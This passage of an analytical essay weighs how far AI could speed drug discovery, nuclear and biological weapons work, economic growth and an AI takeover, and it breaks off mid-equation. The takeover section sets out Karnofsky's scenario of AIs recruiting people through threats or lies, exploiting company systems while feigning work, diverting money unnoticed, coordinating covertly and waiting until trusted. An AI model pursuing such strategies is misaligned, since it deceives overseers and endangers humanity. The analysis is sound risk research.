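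These strong results come from large trials. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes zasocitinib as designed with AI. The drug blocks the same enzyme as deucravacitinib, so chemists already knew that a drug of this kind could help, and the computer contributed a better molecule for that purpose.

Rentosertib was a more ambitious use of AI, because Insilico Medicine used it both to design the drug and to choose its target. The target is an enzyme called TNIK that may drive the scarring in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly lung disease. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from choosing the target to a drug ready for the final tests before human trials. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, puts the usual time at three to four years.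 Saving two years is useful, but with ten years of trials to follow, it shortens the whole project by only about 15 per cent.

The phase 2 trial split 71 patients into four groups for 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while the placebo group could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The company first announced a placebo group loss of 62.3 millilitres, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. The patients on the drug did better by either figure, but each group had only about 18 people.

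Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the first patient in its phase 3 trial a dose in September 2026. The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. In City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), Insilico's chief scientific officer, Ren Feng, tells a meeting that AI-developed drugs haven't yet shown a higher success rate in trials, mainly because too few have finished them. The Nobel-winning chemist Michael Levitt told the same meeting that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins, but "we don't have good computer models for patients".

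A few companies are trying to build them. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, simulates trials on virtual patients. It sent Reuters its predictions for several high-profile trials before the results came out, and five of the first six were right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five right about 11 per cent of the time, so this is promising but weak evidence. If such predictions became reliable, companies could drop many bad drugs before anyone took them. To know how reliable their simulations were, the developers would have to keep comparing them with real trials.

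### Delays that remain without the rules

Amodei blames a good part of the delay on bureaucracy. The time an AI could save by ignoring the rules depends on what caused the delay at each stage.

In Moderna's large trial, volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the immune system needed about two more weeks to respond fully. No law set those times, but the FDA also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the volunteers, and it took 18 days to review the application. Ethical rules mattered even more, because deliberately infecting vaccinated people could have shown much sooner whether the vaccine worked. British scientists infected volunteers with the coronavirus in 2021, but only young, healthy ones under close medical care.

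An AI that ignored all of this would have needed 2 days to design the vaccine, 25 to make the first batch, 42 for the two doses to take effect, and perhaps 21 to infect people and see who fell ill. That comes to 90 days, nearly four times faster than what happened. An AI that thought a million times faster would still have needed almost all of those days. It would also have learned nothing about rare side effects, though that might not matter to an AI that didn't care about its patients.

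Breaking the rules saves less time for slower diseases. Generate Biomedicines (2026) is testing an antibody for severe asthma that patients receive once every 26 weeks. Checking whether one dose lasts that long takes 26 weeks. The trials count asthma attacks over a year, because patients have too few of them in a month to compare the groups.

Companies also spend time between trials raising money, analysing results and signing up hospitals. These delays come from neither biology nor law, and the IQVIA Institute found that they had grown by three months. An AI could legally shorten much of this work. Recruiting patients for an illegal trial would be harder, because the AI would need doctors to give the drug and record what happened, and any of them could report the trial.

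## Weapon design from public sources: what a correct design leaves undone

Nuclear weapons already exist, so anyone who designs one from scratch is repeating what others have done. The main difficulty in designing one is that governments keep the details secret. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, began an experiment to test how much protection that secrecy gave. It asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources.

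### The Nth Country Experiment

Four countries had the bomb at the time, and American analysts worried about which "Nth country" would be next. The laboratory hired David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates (National Security Archive, 2025). Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

The physicists could use the laboratory's computers for unclassified work, but they had to avoid secret documents. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's facial expression might have told them whether their approach was right. Their goal was a weapon that would, in the words of the report, "give a small nation a significant effect on their foreign relations".

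The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of effort, and the experiment ended with an imaginary test the following April. They could have finished much sooner, but they chose the harder of the two kinds of bomb the United States had used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

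Experts disagree about whether the bomb would have worked. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, had told the team it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. But Eby and Germain got different numbers using software the team didn't have, and thought the team's confidence in the predicted size of the explosion was unwarranted. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, concluded that there was no evidence the design was a success, and guessed that it would have produced a few kilotons at most, compared with about 15 at Hiroshima.

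Documents released since then weaken his case a little. In the introduction to a series of secret briefings, Frank said that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified, and one was that it had succeeded. But he had helped run the experiment, and he didn't say how he measured success.

The US Energy Department partly declassified the report in 1995, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). It still withholds the main conclusions, most of the design and the list of publications the team read, so outsiders can't check how much of the design came from open sources. One appendix discusses possible security leaks that the physicists noticed at the laboratory and in print, but the censors removed the details.

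Even with these doubts, the experiment is good evidence for the recombination claim. A very small team turned public knowledge into a design that at least some weapons experts considered workable, and a superintelligence could presumably have done it far faster. But unlike the wartime designers, the team knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of research published since 1945. Frank also suggested that not just any three physicists could have succeeded, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

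Dobson and his colleagues considered their bomb credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Wellerstein doubts that even their own bomb was credible untested, because American and Soviet designers based their confidence on a long series of test explosions. Most of the measurements from those tests are still secret, so an AI limited to public sources would not have them. This matters more to an army, which needs to know roughly how large the explosion will be, than to a terrorist, who might accept a bomb that performs far below its design.

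### What the Manhattan Project spent its money on

A finished design is useless without fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. About $1.2 billion went to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and $390 million to the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost about $74 million. Oak Ridge employed around 80,000 people at its peak, compared with several thousand at Los Alamos.

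An AI that supplied the bomb designs for free would therefore have cut the Manhattan Project's cost by about 4 per cent. It would not have saved much time either, because the plants and the laboratory worked in parallel. After a year of operation, Oak Ridge had produced only enough uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and it could not have supplied enough for a second until January 1946. Los Alamos struggled with the plutonium bomb until the summer of 1945, but Hanford began sending it plutonium only in February of that year.

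These figures leave out the thinking that went into designing the plants. In 1942 nobody knew the best way to enrich uranium, so the project paid for several methods at once. A superintelligence might have picked the best one immediately and designed a cheaper plant for it, but people would still have had to build the plant and wait while it ran.

The Nth Country physicists faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Their report estimated that facilities to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, including the wages of several hundred people. One year of operation would have taken roughly a hundred times as much labour as the design.

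Governments have concentrated their controls on this stage. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the greatest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Plants are also harder to hide than calculations. South Africa built its bombs in a relatively small, secret programme, but American intelligence followed it in reasonable detail.

### Skills that the blueprints leave out

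The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that a country with a correct design and the material would still lack essential practical skills, which people acquire only by doing the work. They also suggest that if designers retired without training successors, the world would partly "uninvent" the bomb. A later generation could build one again but would have to relearn much of what the first designers knew.

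The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* begins with a mistake by the Manhattan Project's physicists, who expected the design to be easy once they had the material. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too simple. The design turned out to require a huge amount of engineering.

Their best evidence comes from attempts to copy the bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and Soviet spy, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the project top priority. They still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain, which had sent scientists to work on the American bomb, took even longer.

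The historian Dennis adds a case from within the United States in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. When the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing.

Each of these cases has another possible explanation. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country ruined by war, which might have taken four years even if Fuchs had passed on every skill at Los Alamos. Livermore's designers were trying new materials and methods, so Los Alamos's written knowledge covered only part of their work. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all succeeded with their first nuclear tests, which shows that a careful programme can acquire the skills it needs before its first explosion.

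Pakistan is a closer test of how much a design helps. According to news reports that Dennis cites cautiously, China gave it blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. This apparently did little to speed up Pakistan's programme, whose engineers still had to learn how to build the device. If the reports are right, neither the design nor the material was the main bottleneck.

Dennis nevertheless thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge only slows a programme down, causing more early failures and higher costs. Skills can move with people. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often had to hire someone who had trained with its inventor, even though he and his colleagues had published many papers. Manufacturers can also build skills into equipment. A standard method for copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but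 laboratories now buy a machine that does it. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly.

MacKenzie and Spinardi define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into words, in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. If people simply haven't written something down, an AI could learn it by questioning them or watching them work. If they can't put it into words, the AI needs practice of its own, as the graphene-stacking robot did. Weapons designers also told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their software did not remove the need for human judgement. A superintelligence might develop better judgement, but human designers had learned from real explosions whether theirs was any good.

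### Novices with a chatbot in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much written advice helps people with little or no laboratory experience in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, ranging from measuring small amounts of liquid to growing cells. Together, the tasks resembled the work involved in making a virus in a laboratory.

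The participants had a goal for each task but no instructions or teacher. They had to find out for themselves which materials they needed and how the equipment worked. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, that difference means very little. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 69 per cent against 55 per cent, though this could also be luck.

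Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but it probably didn't increase it tenfold. People with AI help also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

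Their records suggest two reasons why the models didn't help more. The models often gave wrong answers in the task that required the most technical planning, so participants asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A better AI would fix that. Both groups also named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to move your hands. An AI that watched a beginner through a camera and corrected each movement might also help, but the beginner would still have to practise.

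The trial used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, describes a newer study in which novices worked only on computers. Those with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two studies set different tasks and measured different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, they fit the pattern in the nuclear cases, where people acquired the knowledge more easily than the skill. Neither study shows how well a superintelligence would do working with a novice, or with an experienced technician who already has the skills the novices lacked.

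### Recipes for ruin

Someone with a perfect nuclear weapon design still needs fissile material. Nielsen is more worried about a weapon that wouldn't need any. He calls it a "recipe for ruin", meaning something simple, easy to carry out, immensely destructive and almost impossible to control. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) connects the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing it. Nobody knows of such a recipe. Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks the available evidence doesn't justify any confidence that it is false.

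Nielsen points out that nuclear weapons are expensive because of how people have to make them, not because of the energy they contain. A kiloton is a little over 4 trillion joules, and that much electricity would cost roughly $50,000. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, and production plants account for most of the difference. Physicists know of no cheap alternative to those plants, but the amount of energy in a weapon doesn't rule one out.

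To show how a danger could go unnoticed, Nielsen imagines a planet whose sand is made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and keep burning on its oxygen. The inhabitants are safe only because they don't know enough chemistry to start a fire, which could then spread across the planet.

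The example proves that such a world is possible, but not that we live in one. A common counterargument is that if a catastrophe were easy to trigger, it would already have happened by accident. Nielsen replies that accidents produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands how matter behaves can go straight to the dangerous ones. This is a good reply, but it also weakens the case for his worry, because an arrangement that nature has never produced by chance in billions of years may also be difficult for people to produce on purpose. The recipe would then no longer be cheap and easy.

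Whether an AI could find a recipe depends on what people have already measured. If chemists on the magnesium planet had recorded how much heat burning magnesium releases and how much heat it takes to break up carbon dioxide, an AI could compare the two numbers and recognise the danger without lighting anything. Without those records, someone would have to do the experiments first.

Biology would usually require more observations, because the danger depends on contingent facts as well as on physics. Whether something can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems respond to it. Reasoning can still reveal a possible danger early. Nielsen describes how biologists publicly abandoned research towards one kind of artificial bacterium because they had concluded from existing knowledge, before anyone had made it, that natural immune defences might not recognise it.

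## Goals that may need no invention: a richer world and a takeover by known means

An AI could do enormous good or harm using only techniques people already use. Stuart Russell thinks general-purpose AI could make everyone on Earth prosperous this way. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks AIs no cleverer than skilled people could overpower humanity. If either is right, it matters much less whether a superintelligence can invent things on request.

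### What a tenfold richer world would be worth

Russell begins with a standard of living that people in a rich country would consider respectable. He sets it, somewhat arbitrarily by his own account, at a level higher than that of 88 per cent of Americans. Bringing everyone in the world up to that level would raise annual world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion, roughly $96,000 per person.

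He then converts the extra income into a single sum today, using a discount rate of 5 per cent. At that rate, $100 in the bank pays $5 a year for ever, so a permanent income is worth its yearly amount divided by 0.05. The extra income is therefore worth

($750 trillion − $76 trillion) / 0.05 = $13,480 trillion,

or about $13.5 quadrillion. This assumes that the whole increase arrives at once. If it all arrived ten years from now, it would be worth $8.3 quadrillion (13.48 / 1.05¹⁰). Russell gives $9.4 quadrillion for an increase phased in over ten years, since part of it comes sooner, and $6.8 quadrillion for one phased in over twenty.

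Output would have to grow by about 26 per cent a year to reach $750 trillion in ten years, and by 12 per cent a year to reach it in twenty. The last tenfold increase in output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, an average of 1.2 per cent a year.

The calculation shows how valuable the goal is, but not whether an AI could reach it. The $750 trillion comes from the living standard Russell chose, not from an estimate of what AI systems could produce. He also leaves out the cost of the machines and compares the richer world with one in which output stays at $76 trillion forever.

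Russell's case that nobody needs to invent anything is stronger. About one American in eight already lives at or above this standard of living, so people already know how to build the houses, clinics and schools it requires. The last tenfold increase depended on railways, electricity, computers and many other inventions, whereas the next could come from using them more widely. But his plan also relies on robots dexterous enough to build houses and perform surgery, which did not exist when he wrote. His argument therefore assumes that engineers have already invented general-purpose AI and given it capable bodies.

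### Booking a school like a flight

Russell compares the result to booking a flight. In getAbstract Journal's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he says he can tap on his phone for a minute in Lucerne and be in Los Angeles the next day. With general-purpose AI, a village could order a new school or have its fields replanted after a flood in the same way. He calls this "everything as a service".

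In his slides *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell says that getting to Australia took ten years and $1 billion in 1800, and one day and $1,000 in 2020. In McKinsey Global Institute's *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society*, he adds that the traveller of 200 years ago had about an 80 per cent chance of dying. Travel has become vastly cheaper and easier, but these numbers exaggerate the change. In 1787 and 1788 the First Fleet carried about 1,400 people from England to Australia in just over eight months, and fewer than one in twenty died.

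A traveller can book a flight with a minute on the phone because other people spent a century building aircraft, airports and refineries, and an airline already has the seat. If everyone in Lucerne asked to fly tomorrow, most would have to wait. An AI with robots and cement could start building the village school immediately, but concrete normally takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, and replanted crops need months to grow.

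Russell expects prices to collapse because the cost of anything consists of payments to people, from miners' wages to factory owners' profits. If machines did all the work, including building and maintaining themselves, almost all of those costs would disappear, though he thinks this would take a long time. But landowners receive rent because land is scarce, and replacing workers with robots doesn't make it less scarce. Russell accepts that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive. In his slides, he compares fighting over wealth in such a world to fighting over who has more digital copies of a newspaper. The comparison fits lessons and software, which machines can copy almost for free, but it doesn't fit scarce land, such as building plots beside Lake Lucerne.

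Energy, unlike land, is something people can produce more of, but only by building more equipment. Americans use nearly four times as much energy per person as the world average, so giving everyone an American way of life could require an energy system nearly four times as large as today's. Sunlight could supply that much, but factories would have to make the panels, batteries and power lines.

Robots could also build more factories and more robots, so capacity would grow exponentially. Tenfold growth takes about 3.3 doublings, which would be less than seven years if capacity doubled every two years and almost seventeen if it doubled every five. Russell's phase-in periods are therefore possible, but they depend on how fast machines can reproduce an industrial economy, which nobody has measured.

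### Known technology that people don't adopt

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however quickly its abilities improve. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates three activities: researchers invent new AI methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations decide to use those products. Each activity has its own speed limit, so a much better AI model doesn't by itself make a hospital or a ministry change how it works.

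In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as a historical parallel. Power stations began selling electricity in the 1880s, but American factories didn't get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until around 1920. To gain much from the motors, owners had to rearrange buildings designed around a single steam engine.

Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of air traffic controllers, who still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century although the cost of failing to modernise it is enormous. Nobody has to invent a replacement, but agencies, airlines and governments have to agree on a change. The existing-means claim can therefore be true of a goal that people still fail to reach for decades. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer,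 Yascha Mounk, recalls a technologist who pointed to a green field in 2017 and said that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. California's housing shortage was as bad as ever in 2026.

A general-purpose AI could do some of the work of adoption itself, such as redesigning the factory, retraining the staff and filling in the planning application. Companies that let it do so might drive slower competitors out of business. But it could not legally approve its own application. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that these outside limits would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending their framework "unless and until" the trend breaks, for example through self-improvement (*What will be left for us to work on?*, AI as Normal Technology, 2026).

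### Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs

A hostile AI would not need to persuade every planning office to cooperate. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) assumes that AIs have somehow come to want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it, and argues that they could succeed. His AIs are about as capable as skilled people who work from home, whereas other writers give the AIs superhuman minds and inventions such as Yudkowsky's nanotechnology.

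His argument depends on how many AIs there would be. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers used for training could then provide 10³⁰/10¹⁴, or 10¹⁶, seconds of running time. That is about 317 million years, enough to run some 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so they could put in as many hours as 1.4 billion people.

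The figure depends on training taking far more computing than running the system. If training took a thousandth as much computing and each copy still needed the same amount to run, there would be only about 300,000 copies. Karnofsky expects any initial number to grow, because the AIs could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

People could still switch the computers off, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky calls this an "AI headquarters" and suggests several ways to get one. The AIs could recruit people, through threats, lies or honest promises of good treatment later, and have them rent servers and buy property. They could find security holes in their own company's computers and pretend to be doing the company's work. If armies already used AIs to operate drones, the AIs could defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

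From there, the AIs would build military equipment, take control of other people's computers or develop weapons until they could defeat everyone else. Karnofsky thinks this could happen even if people had deliberately created very few AIs. A single AI could break into enough servers to copy itself, then recruit a few helpers and earn money to rent more servers.

Most of these steps require no new science. Criminals already break into networks, spies recruit agents, and factories make drones. But in Karnofsky's scenario the AIs also do research, including on biological weapons, where they would face the same problems with materials and testing as anyone else. He claims that they would not need to think better than people do, which is slightly different from claiming that they would not need to invent anything.

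### Would the AIs act together?

Many companies and governments will have AIs, but Karnofsky argues that these won't keep one another in check if they have more in common with each other than with us and are willing to cooperate. He says little about how they would cooperate, beyond suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to one another.

By 2025 Karnofsky thought this difficulty was likely. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guesses that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from the need for AIs at different companies to coordinate. He also thinks the good side usually wins when it has 90 per cent of the resources, so AIs that stayed loyal could help defeat the others. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife co-founded it, but these remarks concern AI systems in general.

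A plot that involves many AIs would be hard to keep secret. If the plotters had to approach 1,000 other AIs, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting them, the plot would stay secret only about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). Copies of one model are not independent, though. If one would keep the secret, most of the others probably would too. A conspiracy among copies of a single model is therefore much more plausible than one among models that rival companies trained separately.

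Karnofsky suggests that an AI's best strategy might be to stay honest and helpful while people put it in charge of more and more, and to try to take over only when it already ran most of the economy. Slow adoption would delay such an AI but might not stop it. But waiting is risky for the AI, because companies keep replacing old models with new ones, and a new model might not share the old one's goals.

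### Knowledge scattered among people

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks fear of a takeover comes partly from drawing the wrong lesson from chess. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), he notes that the program Stockfish is rated 3,545 and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, 2,839. Under the standard rating formula, Carlsen would score fewer than two points in a hundred games. But both players can see the whole board and the rules never change, so a program can improve by calculating more. A general has to plan with incomplete and often wrong information, and a company finds out what customers want only by trying to sell them something.

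Lee draws on a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners would fail because the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. A farmer knows which field floods, and a mechanic knows which supplier sends faulty parts. No public dataset contains most of this knowledge, and nobody can deduce it from general principles. Lee concludes that many specialised AIs will share power, and that the best AI for designing rockets will belong to a rocket company. He adds that armies and weapons manufacturers are unlikely to teach their skills to an AI that wants to build a robot army.

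One of his readers replied that programs also play well when they can't see everything. AlphaStar, for example, beats almost all human players at *StarCraft*, a war game in which opponents hide their forces. This weakens the contrast with chess but doesn't answer Hayek's point, because nobody can practise a real war millions of times under fixed rules, as a program can with *StarCraft*.

A better reply is that an AI could learn local knowledge on the job. In Karnofsky's scenario, rocket companies, banks and armies already use AIs, so those AIs would see the private records and talk to the mechanic. Each would know only its own part of the economy, so they would have to pool their knowledge to take over. Lee's objection therefore makes a takeover by one isolated AI much less likely, but his world of many specialised AIs would protect people only if those AIs didn't cooperate against humans.

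An AI with money could also do without much of this knowledge. Hayek's own solution to scattered knowledge was the price system, which lets someone buy a tin can without knowing how to mine tin. An AI could likewise pay a builder who knows the local ground. If a million copies each earned $50,000 a year, they would make $50 billion a year, more than the Manhattan Project cost after adjusting for inflation. However, the money would normally go to the company that owned the AIs, so the AIs would have to divert it without alerting accountants, banks or tax authorities. Wages would also fall if hundreds of millions of copies competed for the same work.

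Most of the workers at the Manhattan Project's uranium plants at Oak Ridge didn't know they were helping to make a bomb. This suggests that people would help an AI without understanding what they were doing and why, which Lee doubts. But the workers did know that they were working for their own government in wartime, and an AI would have to fake that.

*AI as Normal Technology* repeats Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But an AI might not need to be better at this to recruit helpers. If it contacted ten million people and only one in 10,000 agreed to help, it would have 1,000 helpers, many of whom might believe they were just doing well-paid work. However, some of the millions who refused would probably report it.

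### Servers, power stations and weapons

Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs could fit into a fairly small space, perhaps underground. A rough calculation with recent hardware makes this doubtful. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses 700 watts, so it could run at most ten of Karnofsky's copies. His 300 million or so would need about 32 million chips and 22 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Even a million copies would use 70 megawatts, plus more for cooling, and an electricity company would notice such a large customer. Better chips would reduce these figures, and the AIs would not need to hide while people were willingly building data centres for them.

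Once the AIs attacked openly, their supply of power and parts would become a weakness, because people mine the fuel, repair the power lines and make the chips. AIs that killed or imprisoned those people would first need enough robots to replace them, and building those robots would face the same factory limits as Russell's richer world. The AIs could instead threaten people into continuing to work, but those workers could sabotage the machines.

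AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that people who fear catastrophe often confuse an AI's abilities with its power. Even 300 million excellent engineers can't hold territory if they control only their own keyboards. Karnofsky's argument needs them to turn ability into power, and they could fail at any step, from earning money to defending a headquarters.

There is some evidence about one of those steps. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The agents needed no new science to do this. Getting into a few organisations' computers is very far from controlling the servers, factories and weapons that a takeover would require.

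A takeover also differs from Russell's goal in how it can fail. If general-purpose AI achieved only half of the increase he describes, billions of people would still be much better off. A half-finished takeover would give people a reason and time to fight back. On the other hand, the AIs would only have to become stronger than whoever resisted them, not supply everyone on Earth with a house and a clinic. Army officers have overthrown many governments using soldiers and weapons that were already there. But they needed the rest of the country to go along with them afterwards, and none of them took over the world.

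### What this means for risk

If no AI can produce a decisive invention on request, a takeover would have to use these slower steps. People would have more than a few days to notice unexplained payments, large orders for chips or AIs that lied about their work. They could check who rents large amounts of computing power, keep AIs away from weapons, and use separately trained AIs to watch one another. Narayanan argued in September 2026 that people will keep doing the parts of a job that are hard to specify, and that this bottleneck is good because it keeps them in control. He thinks that control could break down if companies let AI systems build their successors without people involved.

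These protections work only if people keep them in place, and companies have a strong reason to remove them, because an AI that has to wait for human approval does less work than one that doesn't. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but points out that populations often go from peace to revolt quickly once they see a chance of winning. The philosopher Dan Williams broadly sympathises with the sceptical arguments, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he concludes that they show, at most, that AI will transform the world more slowly and less completely than its most excited forecasters expect.

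Slowness would help a great deal against a takeover by known means if people used the time to limit what AIs control, but much less if they spent those years handing AIs their companies, power stations and armies. An AI that controlled these would already have the equipment and the help that the "just ask" invention was supposed to make unnecessary.

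## How much faster thinking speeds up research: economic models of the bottleneck

Thinking alone can sometimes settle a mathematical problem, but an AI that designed Moderna's vaccine instantly would have saved only two days out of eleven months. Economists have written equations for research that cover both extremes, and the results depend heavily on one number, which describes how easily thinking can replace everything else research requires.

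### More combinations than anyone can develop

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman published a model called recombinant growth, in which people get new ideas by putting two old ones together. A set of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten ideas make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make 499,500.

Most pairs of ideas are worthless, and someone has to test them to find out which. Suppose a society has 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. It can try 1,000 pairs a year, and one in a hundred yields a new idea. After a year it has 110 ideas, which make 5,995 pairs. It has tried 1,000 pairs but gained 1,045, so the backlog of untried pairs has grown and will grow faster the next year. Weitzman concluded that growth may ultimately depend on people's capacity to develop ideas, because there will always be plenty to develop.

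This supports the recombination claim, since it implies that many combinations remain untried. An AI would help most by choosing which ones to try. If it raised the success rate to one in ten, the same 1,000 trials would produce 100 new ideas instead of ten.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model AI as a guide of this sort. They allow combinations of any size, so n ideas give 2ⁿ combinations, and 100 ideas give about 10³⁰. If the world has A ideas, a researcher can reach only A^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. Better search tools raise φ. With φ at 0.5, a researcher can reach 100 ideas out of 10,000 but only 1,000 out of a million, so each researcher's share shrinks as knowledge grows.

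A second number, θ, describes how well researchers can predict which combinations are valuable. A researcher with Z possible combinations makes discoveries in proportion to (Z^θ − 1)/θ. When θ is almost zero, this is close to the natural logarithm of Z. A researcher with 100 ideas, which can be combined in 2^100 ways, then scores 69, and one with 200 ideas scores twice that. If AI raises θ to 0.1, the first researcher scores 10,230 and the second about 10 million. Better prediction therefore helps most when the researcher knows a great deal, as a superintelligence would.

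Agrawal and colleagues then assume that this advantage fades. As knowledge grows, the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any method of prediction to handle, and θ falls back towards zero. Growth settles at λg/(1 − φ), where g is the growth rate of the number of researchers and λ allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If g is 1 per cent, λ is 0.75 and φ is 0.5, knowledge grows by 1.5 per cent a year. Raising φ to 0.75 doubles that rate permanently, whereas raising θ increases growth only temporarily.

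They assumed the fading for a practical reason. If θ stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually speed up without limit, which they think no reasonable economic model could handle. The formula also treats researchers as people, whose numbers grow slowly, but if AI systems count as researchers, g could be enormous.

The 2018 model doesn't represent experiments separately. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, producing a design and testing it. They warn that any stage can become a bottleneck, but they multiply the productivities of the four stages together, so doubling one doubles the total no matter how slow the others are. Other ways of combining the stages give very different results.

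### When thinking has a ceiling

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose experiments become 1 per cent more expensive relative to thinking. If a laboratory trying to keep its costs down responds by using 2 per cent more thinking per experiment, the elasticity is 2. If it uses only 0.5 per cent more, the elasticity is 0.5.

Call the amount of thinking K and the amount of experimenting E, give them equal weight, and set both to 1 at the start. With an elasticity of 0.5, the standard formula is

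output = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/E).

Ten times as much thinking gives 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8 times the output. With unlimited thinking, the 0.5/K term falls to zero and output doubles. Only more experiments can raise it further. This is the same speed-up formula as before, applied to a project that spends half its time on thinking.

With an elasticity of 2, the formula becomes

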